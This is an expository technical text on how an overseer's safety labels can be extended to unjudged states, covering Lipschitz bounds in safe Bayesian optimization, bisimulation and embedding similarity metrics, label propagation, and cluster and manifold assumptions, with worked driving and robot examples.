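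In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest obtaining L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This is plausible for a machine, but no law of physics limits how quickly an overseer's judgment changes from one situation to the next. Even in physical settings, researchers don't always derive L. Murali and colleagues, for example, used the same value for Martian terrain as for their randomly generated grids.

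### Cliff edges

Suppose the lawn ends at a retaining wall, where the score drops from 0.8 to 0 within a centimetre. L must then be at least 80 per metre, and a score of 0.8 reaches less than 4 millimetres. This short reach applies everywhere on the lawn, because a single L has to allow for the steepest place. If the drop is instantaneous, no finite L is large enough. Turchetta and colleagues accept that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge, and they give discontinuous safety as an example. Wachi and colleagues exclude cliffs, rocks and hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next. A child running out from behind a parked car would be a hazard of this last kind.

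Some abrupt changes in safety are harder to see. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a constant at every step. If the constant is 0.9999, the distance shrinks almost to zero after 100,000 steps. If it is 1.0001, the distance grows about 22,000-fold. A developer who compared the two settings by their numerical difference would consider them almost identical.

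It sometimes helps to change what the score measures. A score for whether the mower is on solid ground changes abruptly at the wall, but a score for its distance from the wall changes by at most a metre for every metre it moves, so L is 1. If the mower is 4 metres from the wall and must stay at least 1 metre away, it can safely move up to 3 metres in any direction. But the overseer has to know where the wall is, and she couldn't have learned that from a single reading of the slope.

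### How many labels would it take?

A position on a lawn has two dimensions, but a description of a traffic situation may need dozens. Suppose k features describe a state, each feature ranges over 30 units, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one feature. A label with a reach of 3 units covers 6 units of each feature, 3 in each direction. Five labels cover the range of one feature, 25 cover two, and 5ᵏ cover k. With ten features, the overseer would need 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 labels. If the typical margin, and therefore the reach, were half as large, she would need 10 billion.

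Computation also becomes harder in high dimensions, since many of these algorithms check every point on a grid of states or settings. Fiedler and colleagues report that this becomes prohibitive even in moderate dimensions, and they propose a variant that searches without a grid. A coarser grid takes less computation, but Tokmak and colleagues warn that its points may be too far apart for any to lie within reach of another. Searching without a grid avoids this problem, but it doesn't enlarge the area that each label covers.

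### Learning the smoothness from data

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the roughness bound during exploration and use it in place of L. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, ranks them by roughness, and chooses a bound high enough to cover nearly all of them. In a test on 200 functions of known roughness, the bound was too low for only two. The algorithm also estimates separate bounds for small regions around the measurements. These local bounds can extend a label's reach considerably, because the roughest parts of a function often lie in unsafe areas that the agent never enters.

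In one comparison, the true roughness was 5. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when its bound on roughness was 1 and failed to find the best setting when its bound was 25, while the new algorithm found the best setting safely. The new algorithm doesn't require a developer to guess a bound, but its guarantee assumes that the real function's roughness comes from the same distribution as that of the randomly generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the real function.

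*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) drops both L and the roughness bound. Its algorithm also generates random functions that fit the measurements, but it uses them directly, counting a setting as safe if even the lowest generated function is above the limit there. The method can allow for cliffs if the developer's model includes functions with sudden jumps. The researchers used it to tune the controller of a real pendulum in 20 iterations, with no unsafe experiments.

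The formal guarantee was much weaker than that test's result. It applied to each experiment separately and allowed a 10% chance of an unsafe setting, or up to two unsafe experiments in 20 on average. It also depended on the real function behaving like the generated ones, and the researchers left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

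## Which measure of similarity makes two states alike for the overseer?

On the lawn, metres were a sensible measure of distance because neighbouring spots usually have similar slopes. A car that relies on a camera has no such obvious measure. But any method that extrapolates labels needs one, whether it certifies a radius around a judged state or copies the nearest judged state's label. Measuring along the surface that the states lie close to doesn't avoid the problem, because a method has to know which states are neighbours before it can trace that surface.

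### What a raw description hides

The simplest option is to compare images pixel by pixel. Suppose a child's head shows behind a parked car and takes up 20 by 20 pixels of a 512 by 320 camera frame. That is 400 of 163,840 pixels, or about 0.24%. By this measure, the frame is almost identical to one without the child, so an approval to drive on given for the frame without the child would carry over to the frame with the child. Dusk changes nearly every pixel, often without changing the overseer's decision.

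*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that predict video of the road ahead. In dangerous scenes, the most important changes often occupy a small region, so the background dominates a training objective that weights all regions equally. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to regions containing other road users. This helps with the child, but not with a patch of ice, which isn't a road user.

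Many systems compare images through embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. These can also miss what matters. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) examined CLIP, a widely used network that places images and text in a shared space, and found that pictures of real objects and of look-alikes were often intermixed. Describing individual objects can help. *RiskWorld* (2026), a system that identifies risks on the road, scored 63.0 with the visual features of individual objects and 54.6 without them on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

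No measure of similarity can help if the description of a state omits the fact that determines the overseer's label. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The safety system lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both a colour and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone.

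In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Camera images could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model predicted that a spill was unlikely in over half of the action sequences that caused one. A description can therefore be good enough to judge the present state but not the next action.

### Similar rewards and similar futures

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, ignore appearance and compare states by their consequences. Their bisimulation metric treats two states as close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

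d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c_T · K_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, between 0 and 1, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states. The Kantorovich distance K_d is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Because d appears on both sides, an algorithm starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. The weights c_R and c_T sum to at most 1. A natural choice is c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, where the discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

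Consider three states and a single action, driving on. In "clear", nobody is behind the parked car, and the state stays clear. In "child", driving on leads to a collision with probability 0.2 and to "clear" with probability 0.8. "Collision" is permanent. Each step earns 1 before a collision and 0 after it, and γ is 0.9. Then:

- d(clear, collision) = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · d(clear, collision), so the distance is 1
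- d(clear, child) = 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 0.2 · 1 = 0.18
- d(child, collision) = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.8 · 1 = 0.82

The clear street and the street with the child look almost the same and earn the same immediate reward, but the metric separates them because they lead to different futures. The clear street at dusk is at distance 0 from the clear street at noon if the two have the same rewards and the same future.

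Ferns and colleagues also prove that distance limits the difference in value. If V(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards from state s, and c_T is at least γ, then

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) / c_R

In the example, the values are 10 for "clear", 8.2 for "child" and 0 for "collision". The first two differ by 1.8, which equals the bound, 0.18 / 0.1. The bound has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, with L = 1 / c_R = 10, so nobody has to guess L. If the lowest acceptable value is 9, a label on "clear" covers states within a distance of (10 − 9) / 10 = 0.1, which excludes "child" at 0.18.

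When several actions are possible, the formula uses the one for which the two states differ most. Two streets may therefore be far apart only because they differ in what would happen if the car swerved onto the pavement. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this kind of worst-case comparison overly pessimistic. A popular variant considers only the actions the agent takes under its current policy, but this is risky for oversight. If the car always stops behind parked cars, "clear" and "child" have the same future, so the distance between them is zero. Approval of driving on in "clear" could then carry over to "child".

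### The metric needs the missing labels

Ferns and colleagues wanted to simplify decision problems whose rewards and transitions are already known. But to measure how similar an unjudged state is to others, their formula requires the reward in that state. If that reward represents the overseer's judgment, it is the label the developer hoped to extrapolate. Computation time also grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes the computation take about 16 times as long.

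Practical methods estimate the rewards and transitions, and errors in either can make a dangerous state look safe. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates a result that, for the variant that follows the agent's policy, no distance can exceed c_R / (1 − c_T) times the largest difference in reward. If the overseer has approved everything so far, all the recorded rewards are equal, so every distance is zero and a single approval covers every state. Liang and colleagues keep the distances above zero by using a reward predictor with built-in randomness. Their method learned faster than competing methods on simulated tasks with rare rewards, but random differences can't show which states the overseer would veto.

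The transitions can mislead in the same direction. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* points out that driving recordings almost always end safely, partly because the drivers resolve most conflicts in time. When the researchers gave two existing video models footage from just before real crashes, the models often predicted no collision. Also training on accident videos made the predictions more realistic. In the example above, a model that put the risk of hitting the child at zero would also put the distance between "clear" and "child" at zero.

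Even without such gaps in the data, learned metrics have been disappointing. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) compared five methods on simulated robots in 370 configurations, many with distractions such as moving backgrounds. A network trained on the metric alone learned to ignore some of the distractions. It did better when trained to predict its own next representation, and adding the metric to that objective generally didn't improve it further. Luo and colleagues note that the exact metric is guaranteed to ignore irrelevant detail, but the approximations used in practice are not.

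### Describing a state by its objects

A developer can also improve the description of each state before using an ordinary measure of similarity. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents that act through text. Its system, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn each observation into a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table". It describes the goal in the same way and updates both descriptions after every step. For each object in the goal, it finds the best match in the current state, comparing first what the object is and then its attributes. The average score of these matches is the predicted reward, which should show how close the agent is to its goal.

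The researchers built a benchmark of 2,454 trajectories from five environments: household chores, science experiments, online shopping, text adventures and stacking blocks. They measured error by how poorly the predicted rewards correlate with the true ones. An error of 0 means perfect correlation, and an error of 0.707 means no correlation.

Reward models trained on labelled examples from one environment did well there, but their error rose by an average of 138% in the other environments. The model trained on shopping had an error of 0.242 on shopping and about 0.707 on chores, blocks and text adventures, where its predictions were useless. StateFactory, which wasn't trained on any of the environments, had an average error of 0.297. A language model asked to score progress directly averaged 0.322, though it did better than StateFactory on blocks and text adventures. A reward model trained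 on labels from all five environments averaged 0.282, slightly better than using StateFactory's description of the state without those labels.

The error depended heavily on how the state was described. It was 0.57 with raw text, 0.43 when the language model extracted a plain-text summary of the state, 0.35 when the model listed objects, and 0.30 when it also separated their attributes. Shen and colleagues explain the last step with the example of a blue mug on a table. If one embedding covers the whole phrase, the colour obscures a change of location.

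These results concern progress rather than an overseer's approval. In the successful trajectories, the true reward rises in equal steps until the expert finishes. StateFactory's score also depends only on objects that appear in the goal. If the goal is a clean mug in the cupboard and a pan is burning on the stove, an overseer could care more about the pan, but the pan doesn't lower the score unless the language model adds it to its description of the goal.

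### Similar for what purpose?

Whether two objects are alike also depends on what the person is trying to do. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot should also pack modelling clay, but not a scrubber, which looks like a paintbrush, or a toothbrush, whose name sounds similar. If the person were collecting painting supplies, the robot should leave the clay out.

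GIFT first gives a language model pairs of trajectories, one that the human prefers and one from a default controller, and asks what intention explains the difference. When the robot meets new objects, the language model uses this intention to match each one to an object from training or to mark it as a "distractor". The robot then applies its original reward function to the translated scene, in which clay, for instance, counts as a paintbrush.

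Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often each method's reward picked the preferred of two trajectories. The preferences came from a known rule, not from people. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill. The other methods used image similarity, text similarity, or the same language model without the inferred intention. Image and text similarity made many errors on deliberately confusing objects even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-offs, because no cut-off can include the clay and exclude the toothbrush when the toothbrush scores higher. On a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured the clay over the confusing objects.

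GIFT depends on the language model inferring the right intention, and Amin and colleagues report that the model may describe intentions too broadly or too narrowly. GIFT doesn't measure its confidence and can't decline to answer. It was also given the names of the objects, whereas a real robot would have to recognise the objects itself. The consequences of a mistake depend on the task. If GIFT wrongly marks clay as a distractor, the bag lacks some clay, but if the intention is to keep liquids away from electronics and GIFT marks a hearing aid as a distractor, the robot may carry coffee over the hearing aid.

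The paper also gives a Lipschitz bound on the error from matching, with dissimilarity as the distance. But the bound measures error against the score that the learned reward would have given the unfamiliar state directly, and GIFT is meant for cases where that score is unreliable. In the experiments, the language model treated two states as either fully similar or not similar at all, so the bound is zero for every accepted match, including the wrong ones.

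### Testing a distance before relying on it

A developer can start by checking whether the description contains enough information. Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about a safety label an observation removes. For the wax, colour images removed 22% of it and infrared images removed 80%. Most of this gap would not have been visible from accuracy, because a simple classifier was right 87% of the time with colour images alone. Its average accuracy over the safe and unsafe classes was only 63%, which suggests that it often missed the rarer class. The estimate of uncertainty removed is a lower bound, so a low figure can also mean that the classifier failed to use information in the images.

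The next step is to show people pairs of states that are close under the metric and ask whether they would give the same verdict on the same action in both. The question should specify the action, since two scenes can be equivalent for braking but not for driving on. The judges also need more information than the agent has. Someone who sees only colour images may consider a safe pan and an overheated one alike, and so confirm the metric's mistake.

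The pairs should include a random sample of the matches the system would use, where each match pairs a new state with the judged state that supplies its label. If people agree with all of 300 such matches, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of matches are wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for missed exits. To show that at most one match in a million is wrong, people would have to check about three million.

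A targeted search finds faults with far fewer pairs, although it doesn't show how common those faults are. *un²CLIP* (2025) uses a benchmark of 135 image pairs that are close together in CLIP's representation but far apart in another vision network's. The images in each pair differ in details such as the direction an object faces or the number of objects. A developer could search driving footage for pairs on which two networks disagree in this way and show them to the overseer.

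Another useful test is whether a metric separates states that only look alike from states that deserve the same label. Luo and colleagues compare the average distance between random observations, N, with the average distance between observations of the same situation under different distractions, P. Their score is (N − P) / (N + P), which is 0.8 if N is 0.9 and P is 0.1. But most random pairs show obviously different scenes, so a metric could score well and still fail to distinguish the two streets with the parked car.

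Shen and colleagues used a harder test, in which an embedding had to place a description closer to a paraphrase than to a contradiction. Results on this test predicted performance. An embedding that passed only 67% of the time gave StateFactory an error of 0.45 instead of 0.30. For the car, the overseer could supply the empty street at noon, the same street at dusk, and the street at noon with the child. A usable metric has to place the first closer to the second than to the third.

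## How do labels spread through clusters and along low-dimensional surfaces?

With a usable measure of similarity, a developer can copy a label from a judged state to the states closest to it. But most states in a car's recordings have only unjudged states nearby. Label propagation passes a label through these unjudged states, from one to a similar one and then to the next, so the label may end up far from the state where the human gave it. The robot mower couldn't extend its safe area in this way, because its guarantee weakened with every metre from the last measurement. Label propagation offers no such guarantee. It relies on the assumption that the human's verdict seldom changes between similar states, especially where states are common.

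### Averaging over neighbours

A simple version comes from *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003). It has four steps:

1. Every state, judged or not, becomes a point in a graph. Edges join similar states, and the weight of an edge falls as the distance between its two states grows:

   w_ij = exp( −Σₖ (x_ik − x_jk)² / σₖ² )

The weight w_ij measures how similar states i and j are across their features, where x_ik is feature k of state i and σₖ sets how large a difference in that feature still counts as similar. Approved states get the fixed value 1 and vetoed states the fixed value 0. Every unjudged state gets the weighted average of its neighbours' values, f_i = Σⱼ w_ij f_j / Σⱼ w_ij. The algorithm approves a state if its value is above ½.

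The averages depend on one another, so the algorithm has to find them all at once. A single matrix formula gives the answer:

f_u = (D_uu − W_uu)⁻¹ W_ul f_l

The matrix W contains the edge weights, and D has each state's total edge weight on its diagonal. The subscript l selects the judged states and u selects the unjudged ones, so f_l contains the human labels and f_u contains the extrapolated labels.

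A random walk gives the same values. The walk starts at an unjudged state and keeps moving to a random neighbour, choosing heavier edges more often, until it reaches a judged state. The starting state's value is the probability that the walk ends at an approved state. If the overseer has only given approvals so far, every walk ends at an approved state, so every state connected to a judged state gets the value 1.

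Zhu and colleagues arranged 186 points in two spirals and labelled only two of them. Label propagation spread each label along its spiral, whereas a method that copied the nearest labels would have cut across the spirals. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) applies label propagation to the internal activations of language models, and *Probabilistic Label Spreading* (2026) adds an estimate of how uncertain each extrapolated label is.

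### A chain of six states

For example, a car approaching stationary traffic might pass through six successive states, with edges joining each state only to the ones just before and after it. The supervisor approved driving on in state 1 and vetoed it in state 6. If all five edges have a weight of 1, each state in between takes the average of its two neighbours' values. The values then fall in equal steps, and the boundary between approval and veto lies between states 3 and 4.

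If the weight of the fourth edge, between states 4 and 5, falls to one tenth of its original value, a walker in state 4 crosses to state 5 only one time in 11 and otherwise turns back. The boundary therefore moves to that edge. A gap of 1.8 σ in the recordings is enough to reduce the weight this much if neighbouring states are normally one σ apart.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
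| Value with equal edges | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value with a weak fourth edge | 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Can the car still brake in time? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The real hazard begins between states 2 and 3, and both answers miss it. The gap in the recordings was real but unrelated to braking. With equal edges, the algorithm wrongly approves state 3. With the weak link, it wrongly approves states 3 and 4, and gives them higher values than it did with equal edges.

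The formula for what the algorithm minimises shows why it can't find the hazard by itself:

E(f) = ½ Σᵢⱼ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

This sum is small if values change gradually or jump only across weak edges. In the chain with the weak link, the algorithm's answer has a sum of 0.07, while the true rule has a sum of 1 because it drops from 1 to 0 across a full-strength edge.

Zhu and colleagues warn against fully trusting the graph, because its weights are often poor estimates and may not reflect the classifier's purpose. One of their remedies adjusts the values to match a known proportion of approvals. If the developer knows that only one in four of the unjudged states is safe, this adjustment corrects every label in the chain with equal edges. In the chain with the weak link, it corrects state 4, but state 3 is still narrowly approved. To handle wrong human labels, they suggest attaching each label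 to an extra point beside the judged state. The state's own value can then differ from the label if its neighbours' values outweigh the label.

### Clusters that share a label

The weak link in the chain would have been the right place for the boundary if the overseer's verdict changed only where states are rare. This condition is called the cluster assumption. Informally, two states should have the same label if a path between them passes only through regions where states are common. Rigollet (2007) formalized this in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*. Let p(x) be the density of states at x, and choose a threshold λ. The states with p(x) ≥ λ form one or more connected regions, called clusters. The assumption is that within each cluster, the same label is more likely at every state.

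This suggests a simple method: find the clusters from unjudged states, then give each cluster the majority label among its judged states. If the clusters are known exactly and n states have labels, the expected error within the clusters exceeds that of the best possible rule by at most

2 Σⱼ δⱼ exp(−n δⱼ² / 2)

δⱼ is the share of all states that lie in cluster j if the overseer always gives the same verdict there, and it is smaller if she is less consistent. With two clusters that each hold half the states and a consistent overseer, the bound is 0.4% for 50 labels and less than 0.001% for 100. Without the cluster assumption, doubling the number of labels typically at most halves the excess error.

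In practice, the clusters must be estimated, which adds an error that shrinks more slowly as unjudged states accumulate. Rigollet's proof also requires a minimum distance between clusters and rules out clusters with extremely thin parts. Without these conditions, an estimate might merge two clusters with opposite labels or break one cluster into pieces that contain no judged state.

Even when the method finds a small cluster, the overseer may not have labeled any state in it. After 100 judgments of randomly chosen states, a cluster that contains 1% of all states has a 37% chance of containing no label. Rigollet's classifier gives such a cluster the label 0 by default. This is cautious if 0 means a veto, but if the developer coded approvals as 0, the classifier would approve the cluster.

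The theorem covers only states inside the clusters. Unjudged states don't help with labels outside the clusters, because the assumption doesn't cover the states there. *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026) and *Semi-supervised Classification for Noisy Functional Data with Application to Astronomical Spectra* (2026) restate this limit. Both use a distance that makes a path longer where states are sparse, so two states in the same dense region count as close even if the region is long and curved. This distance describes clusters better but doesn't extend the assumption to the states between them.

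A developer can include more states by lowering the threshold λ, but must then assume more. The clusters grow and two of them may join, in which case the assumption requires both to have the same label.

### Pushing the boundary into empty space

A closely related assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between labels runs through a region where states are rare. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes how developers can train a neural network to respect this assumption by penalizing the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions on unlabelled examples. For two labels, the penalty is 0.69 if the network gives each a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. A network tends to be uncertain near its boundary, so moving the boundary to where there are few examples can lower the total penalty.

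A flexible network could also lower the penalty by switching abruptly from one confident answer to another between two neighbouring examples. The training objective therefore also penalises the largest change in the network's prediction within a small distance of each example.

The entropy penalty favours confident predictions whether or not they are correct. If the true boundary runs through common states, training with this penalty pushes the network's boundary away from the true one and makes the network more certain of its mistakes. Mey and Loog, whose survey covers the theory up to 2020, knew of no work that directly formalised low-density separation and proved a guarantee for it. Rigollet's theorem comes closest, but it concerns a method that finds clusters first and then labels them.

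### When the recordings reveal the gap

A gap between clusters helps only if it is detectable in the recordings. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out when it is. If there are n labelled and m unlabelled states, and each of their d features ranges from 0 to 1, neighbouring labelled states are roughly n^(−1/d) apart and neighbouring unlabelled states roughly m^(−1/d) apart.

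Unlabelled states help only when the gap between clusters is narrower than the spacing of the labelled states but wider than the spacing of the unlabelled ones. The labelled states are enough to find a wider gap, and a narrower one can't be detected even with the unlabelled states.

With two features, such as speed and distance to the next vehicle, 100 labelled states are about 0.1 apart and a million unlabelled states are about 0.001 apart, so a gap of 0.05 is visible only in the unlabelled states. With ten features, the labelled states are about 0.63 apart and the unlabelled ones about 0.25 apart, so the same gap is visible in neither. Reducing the spacing to 0.05 would require about 10 trillion unlabelled states.

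These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and they are lower than the theorem requires. When the labels are numerical scores, the theorem's full benefit requires far more than n^(2d) unlabelled states, which is 100 million for 100 labels and two features. Singh and colleagues also show that clusters can overlap, as long as the jumps in density at their edges can be located from the recordings.

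Their analysis reconciles earlier results that showed large benefits from unlabelled data with others that showed none. Many of the negative results assume a fixed problem and a growing number of labels. With enough labels, the labels alone reveal any fixed gap, so unlabelled data doesn't change the long-run rate. This doesn't help an overseer, who may never supply that many labels.

Compressing each state first could help, since the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of features. Epstein and Meir (2019), in *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders*, study this for autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They show that an autoencoder with accurate reconstructions can't bring most pairs of inputs much closer together, so it can reduce the number of features while keeping most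 of the separation between clusters. But the pairs it does bring much closer could be the ones that are dangerous to confuse. For example, an autoencoder could leave out the child behind the parked car and still reconstruct over 99% of the pixels.

### Two meanings of "manifold assumption"

States rarely fill the whole space of possible descriptions. A camera frame has many thousands of pixels, but on an empty motorway it depends mostly on the car's position and direction, the shape of the road, and the light. The possible frames therefore lie near a surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

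According to Mey and Loog, the term "manifold assumption" has caused confusion because some people mean only that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, while others also mean that labels change slowly along that surface. The claim about labels is close to the cluster assumption. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) treats this claim as the special case of the cluster assumption in which the clusters are low-dimensional surfaces.

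Lafferty and Wasserman (2007), in *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression*, prove the result mentioned earlier, that knowing the surface alone gives no advantage. They estimate a smoothly varying score by averaging the labels of nearby states. With n labels and D features, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+D)). If the states lie on a surface of dimension d, it shrinks much faster, in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)). For 10,000 labels, ten features and a four-dimensional surface, the two expressions are about 0.07 and 0.01.

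But an ordinary supervised method gets the faster rate without knowing the surface, because the labelled states it averages already lie on it. The method only has to choose how wide an area to average over, which it can do by setting aside half of the labels and testing several widths on them.

Lafferty and Wasserman also show that smoothing over a graph, in the manner of label propagation, has no better rate than ordinary averaging. They do obtain faster rates by assuming specific links between the labels and the density of states. One of their methods gives every state in a cluster the average score of the judged states in it. Its error is of the order of

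1 / (n πⱼ) + (sⱼ rⱼ)²

where πⱼ is the share of states in cluster j, rⱼ is the cluster's diameter, and sⱼ is the steepest rate at which the true score changes within it. More labels reduce the first term but not the second. If a mower's safety score can change by 0.05 per metre across a cluster 10 metres wide, the average may be off by up to 0.5 at some spots, however many labels the overseer provides.

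### Smoothness along the surface

If labels do change slowly along the surface, a learner can use that directly. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, choose the function f that minimises

(1/l) Σᵢ V(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + γ_A ‖f‖² + γ_I / (l + u)² · Σᵢⱼ w_ij (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

Here l is the number of judged states and u the number of unjudged ones. V penalises disagreement with the human's labels, and ‖f‖² penalises functions that are complicated anywhere in the space of descriptions. The last sum, also used in label propagation, penalises differences in f between states joined by an edge, so it favours functions that change slowly along the surface. The constants γ_A and γ_I weight the two kinds of smoothness.

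Label propagation is transductive, meaning it gives values only to the states in its graph, while the function f is inductive and also covers states that the car meets later. Belkin and colleagues keep the general penalty ‖f‖² partly because the learner has only scattered points from the surface, and partly because labels may not vary smoothly along it.

How much manifold regularization helps depends on the problem. Mey, Viering and Loog (2019), in *A Distribution Dependent and Independent Complexity Analysis of Manifold Regularization*, describe a setting with a limited class of candidate functions where it reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, ignoring logarithmic factors. Niyogi (2013), in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning*, constructs a case where knowing the surface makes an otherwise unlearnable problem easy.

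In Niyogi's example, all states lie on a closed curve, a circle bent into some complicated shape. One half of the curve has the label +1 and the other half −1. A learner that is given the curve only has to find the two points where the label changes. With 100 labels evenly spaced along the curve, it can locate each of these points to within 1% of the curve's length.

A learner that doesn't know the curve can't do well on every problem of this kind. For any number of labels n, Niyogi places 2n short segments of the curve in a row. A thin link connects each segment either to the upper half of the curve, where the label is +1, or to the lower half, where it is −1. Neighbouring segments may belong to different halves, so a learner can't infer a segment's label from its position in the row. With 10 labels there are 20 segments, and at least 10 contain no labelled state. Across all possible arrangements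 of links, a learner mislabels half of those unlabelled segments on average.

The links are so short that labelled states will probably miss them. A very large number of unlabelled states would trace them, so the learner could follow each link to the correct half. The benefit for an overseer would therefore come from recordings of brief transitions between familiar situations, and it would disappear if the developer lost those transitions by thinning out the recordings.

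This is consistent with Lafferty and Wasserman, who keep the surface fixed as labels accumulate, whereas Niyogi lets the curve become more complicated. If there is a limit on how tightly the curve can bend, a learner without the curve eventually catches up, but it may need arbitrarily many labels to do so.

### When the verdict changes among common states

Many human rules have boundaries in the middle of dense data. On a street with a speed limit of 50 km/h, most cars may drive at 45 to 55, forming a single cluster that is densest near the limit. If a supervisor approves 46, 47 and 48 km/h and vetoes 54, a majority vote approves every speed in the cluster. Label propagation would do better. If speeds are evenly spaced and edges between neighbours have equal weight, it would place the boundary at 51 km/h, halfway between the highest approval and the veto. But its accuracy depends on the nearest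 label on each side of the limit. If the veto had been at 58, the boundary would have been at 53.

Withdrawn consent is harder, because the boundary may not match any visible change. Suppose a care robot is helping a patient to stand when she tells it to stop. Her posture, the room and the robot's grip are almost the same a second before and after she speaks. A graph built from camera images would join the two states with a strong edge, so the label from her earlier consent would spread to the state in which she has withdrawn it.

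For both rules, the boundary depends on a fact that a developer can often record, such as the legal limit or whether consent is still in force. The developer can then remove every edge that crosses the boundary, or check the rule separately before using any extrapolated label. This works only for boundaries that the developer knows about in advance. Even in tidy data, a boundary need not follow the gaps, as in the bell-shaped groups that Ben-David and colleagues described.

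### False shortcuts

On a mountain road with hairpin bends, two points may be 15 metres apart in a straight line but 300 metres apart along the road. A graph edge between them lets a label spread directly from one stretch of road to another where conditions may be quite different.

One such edge can reverse the algorithm's decision about a state. Take the chain with the weak fourth edge again, but suppose that states 5 and 6, which lie beyond that edge, really are unsafe. State 5 starts with a value of 0.07. Adding a false edge of weight 1 between state 5 and state 1, which the supervisor approved, raises state 5's value to 0.52, so the algorithm approves it.

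False edges become more common if σ is too large, because distant states then count as similar. If σ is too small, Zhu and colleagues note, each state's value depends almost entirely on its nearest neighbour. The algorithm then repeatedly finds the unjudged state closest to a labelled one and copies the label, so an early mistake can pass to every state labelled afterwards. They propose choosing the σ that makes the extrapolated labels most confident, with a correction to prevent σ from shrinking to zero. This can work well if the classes are clearly separate. In oversight, however, a false edge may spread the wrong label with high confidence, so confident values aren't evidence that the edges are correct. Adding more human labels helps, but with very few labels the method has further problems, even on a correct graph.

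### Rare states and states off the surface

Dangerous situations are often rare, so many fall outside the dense clusters where Rigollet's theorem applies. Recording more ordinary driving doesn't change this, because a situation that occurs in one in a million states stays roughly that rare however many states the car collects. Rigollet suggests a third label, "reject", for states outside the clusters. A classifier trained only on human labels could then classify these states, or the system could decline to classify them if it has too few labels.

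For a car, declining would mean slowing down or asking a person. The developer can set how often this happens by choosing λ. At ten decisions per second, rejecting 1% of states would produce 360 requests an hour, which no supervisor would tolerate for long. Rejecting 0.01% would produce about four an hour but require a much lower λ. The clusters would then include far rarer states, whose labels may differ from those of the common states around them.

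Some states lie off the surface, such as a skid, a broken camera, or an impossible scene from a faulty prediction model. The manifold assumption doesn't cover them, since it concerns only changes along the surface. In his analysis, Niyogi sets the target function to zero there, which is harmless because such states never occur in his examples. Manifold regularization does produce values off the surface, but the general penalty ‖f‖² largely determines them.

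Label propagation can even give such states labels with extreme confidence. Suppose a new state is 5σ from the nearest approved state, 6σ from the nearest vetoed one, and has no other neighbours. The edge weights are e⁻²⁵ and e⁻³⁶, both practically zero, but the algorithm divides by their sum, and the first is about 60,000 times the second. The new state therefore gets a value of 0.99998, although it resembles neither neighbour. A developer can catch this by checking a state's total edge weight before using its value, but the check fails if the description of the state omits whatever makes it unusual.

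### Labels that arrive because something went wrong

The theorems also assume that the overseer's labels are missing at random, meaning that among states with the same description, whether a state has a label does not depend on what the label would be. Lafferty and Wasserman call this assumption crucial and remark that machine learning researchers rarely emphasise it.

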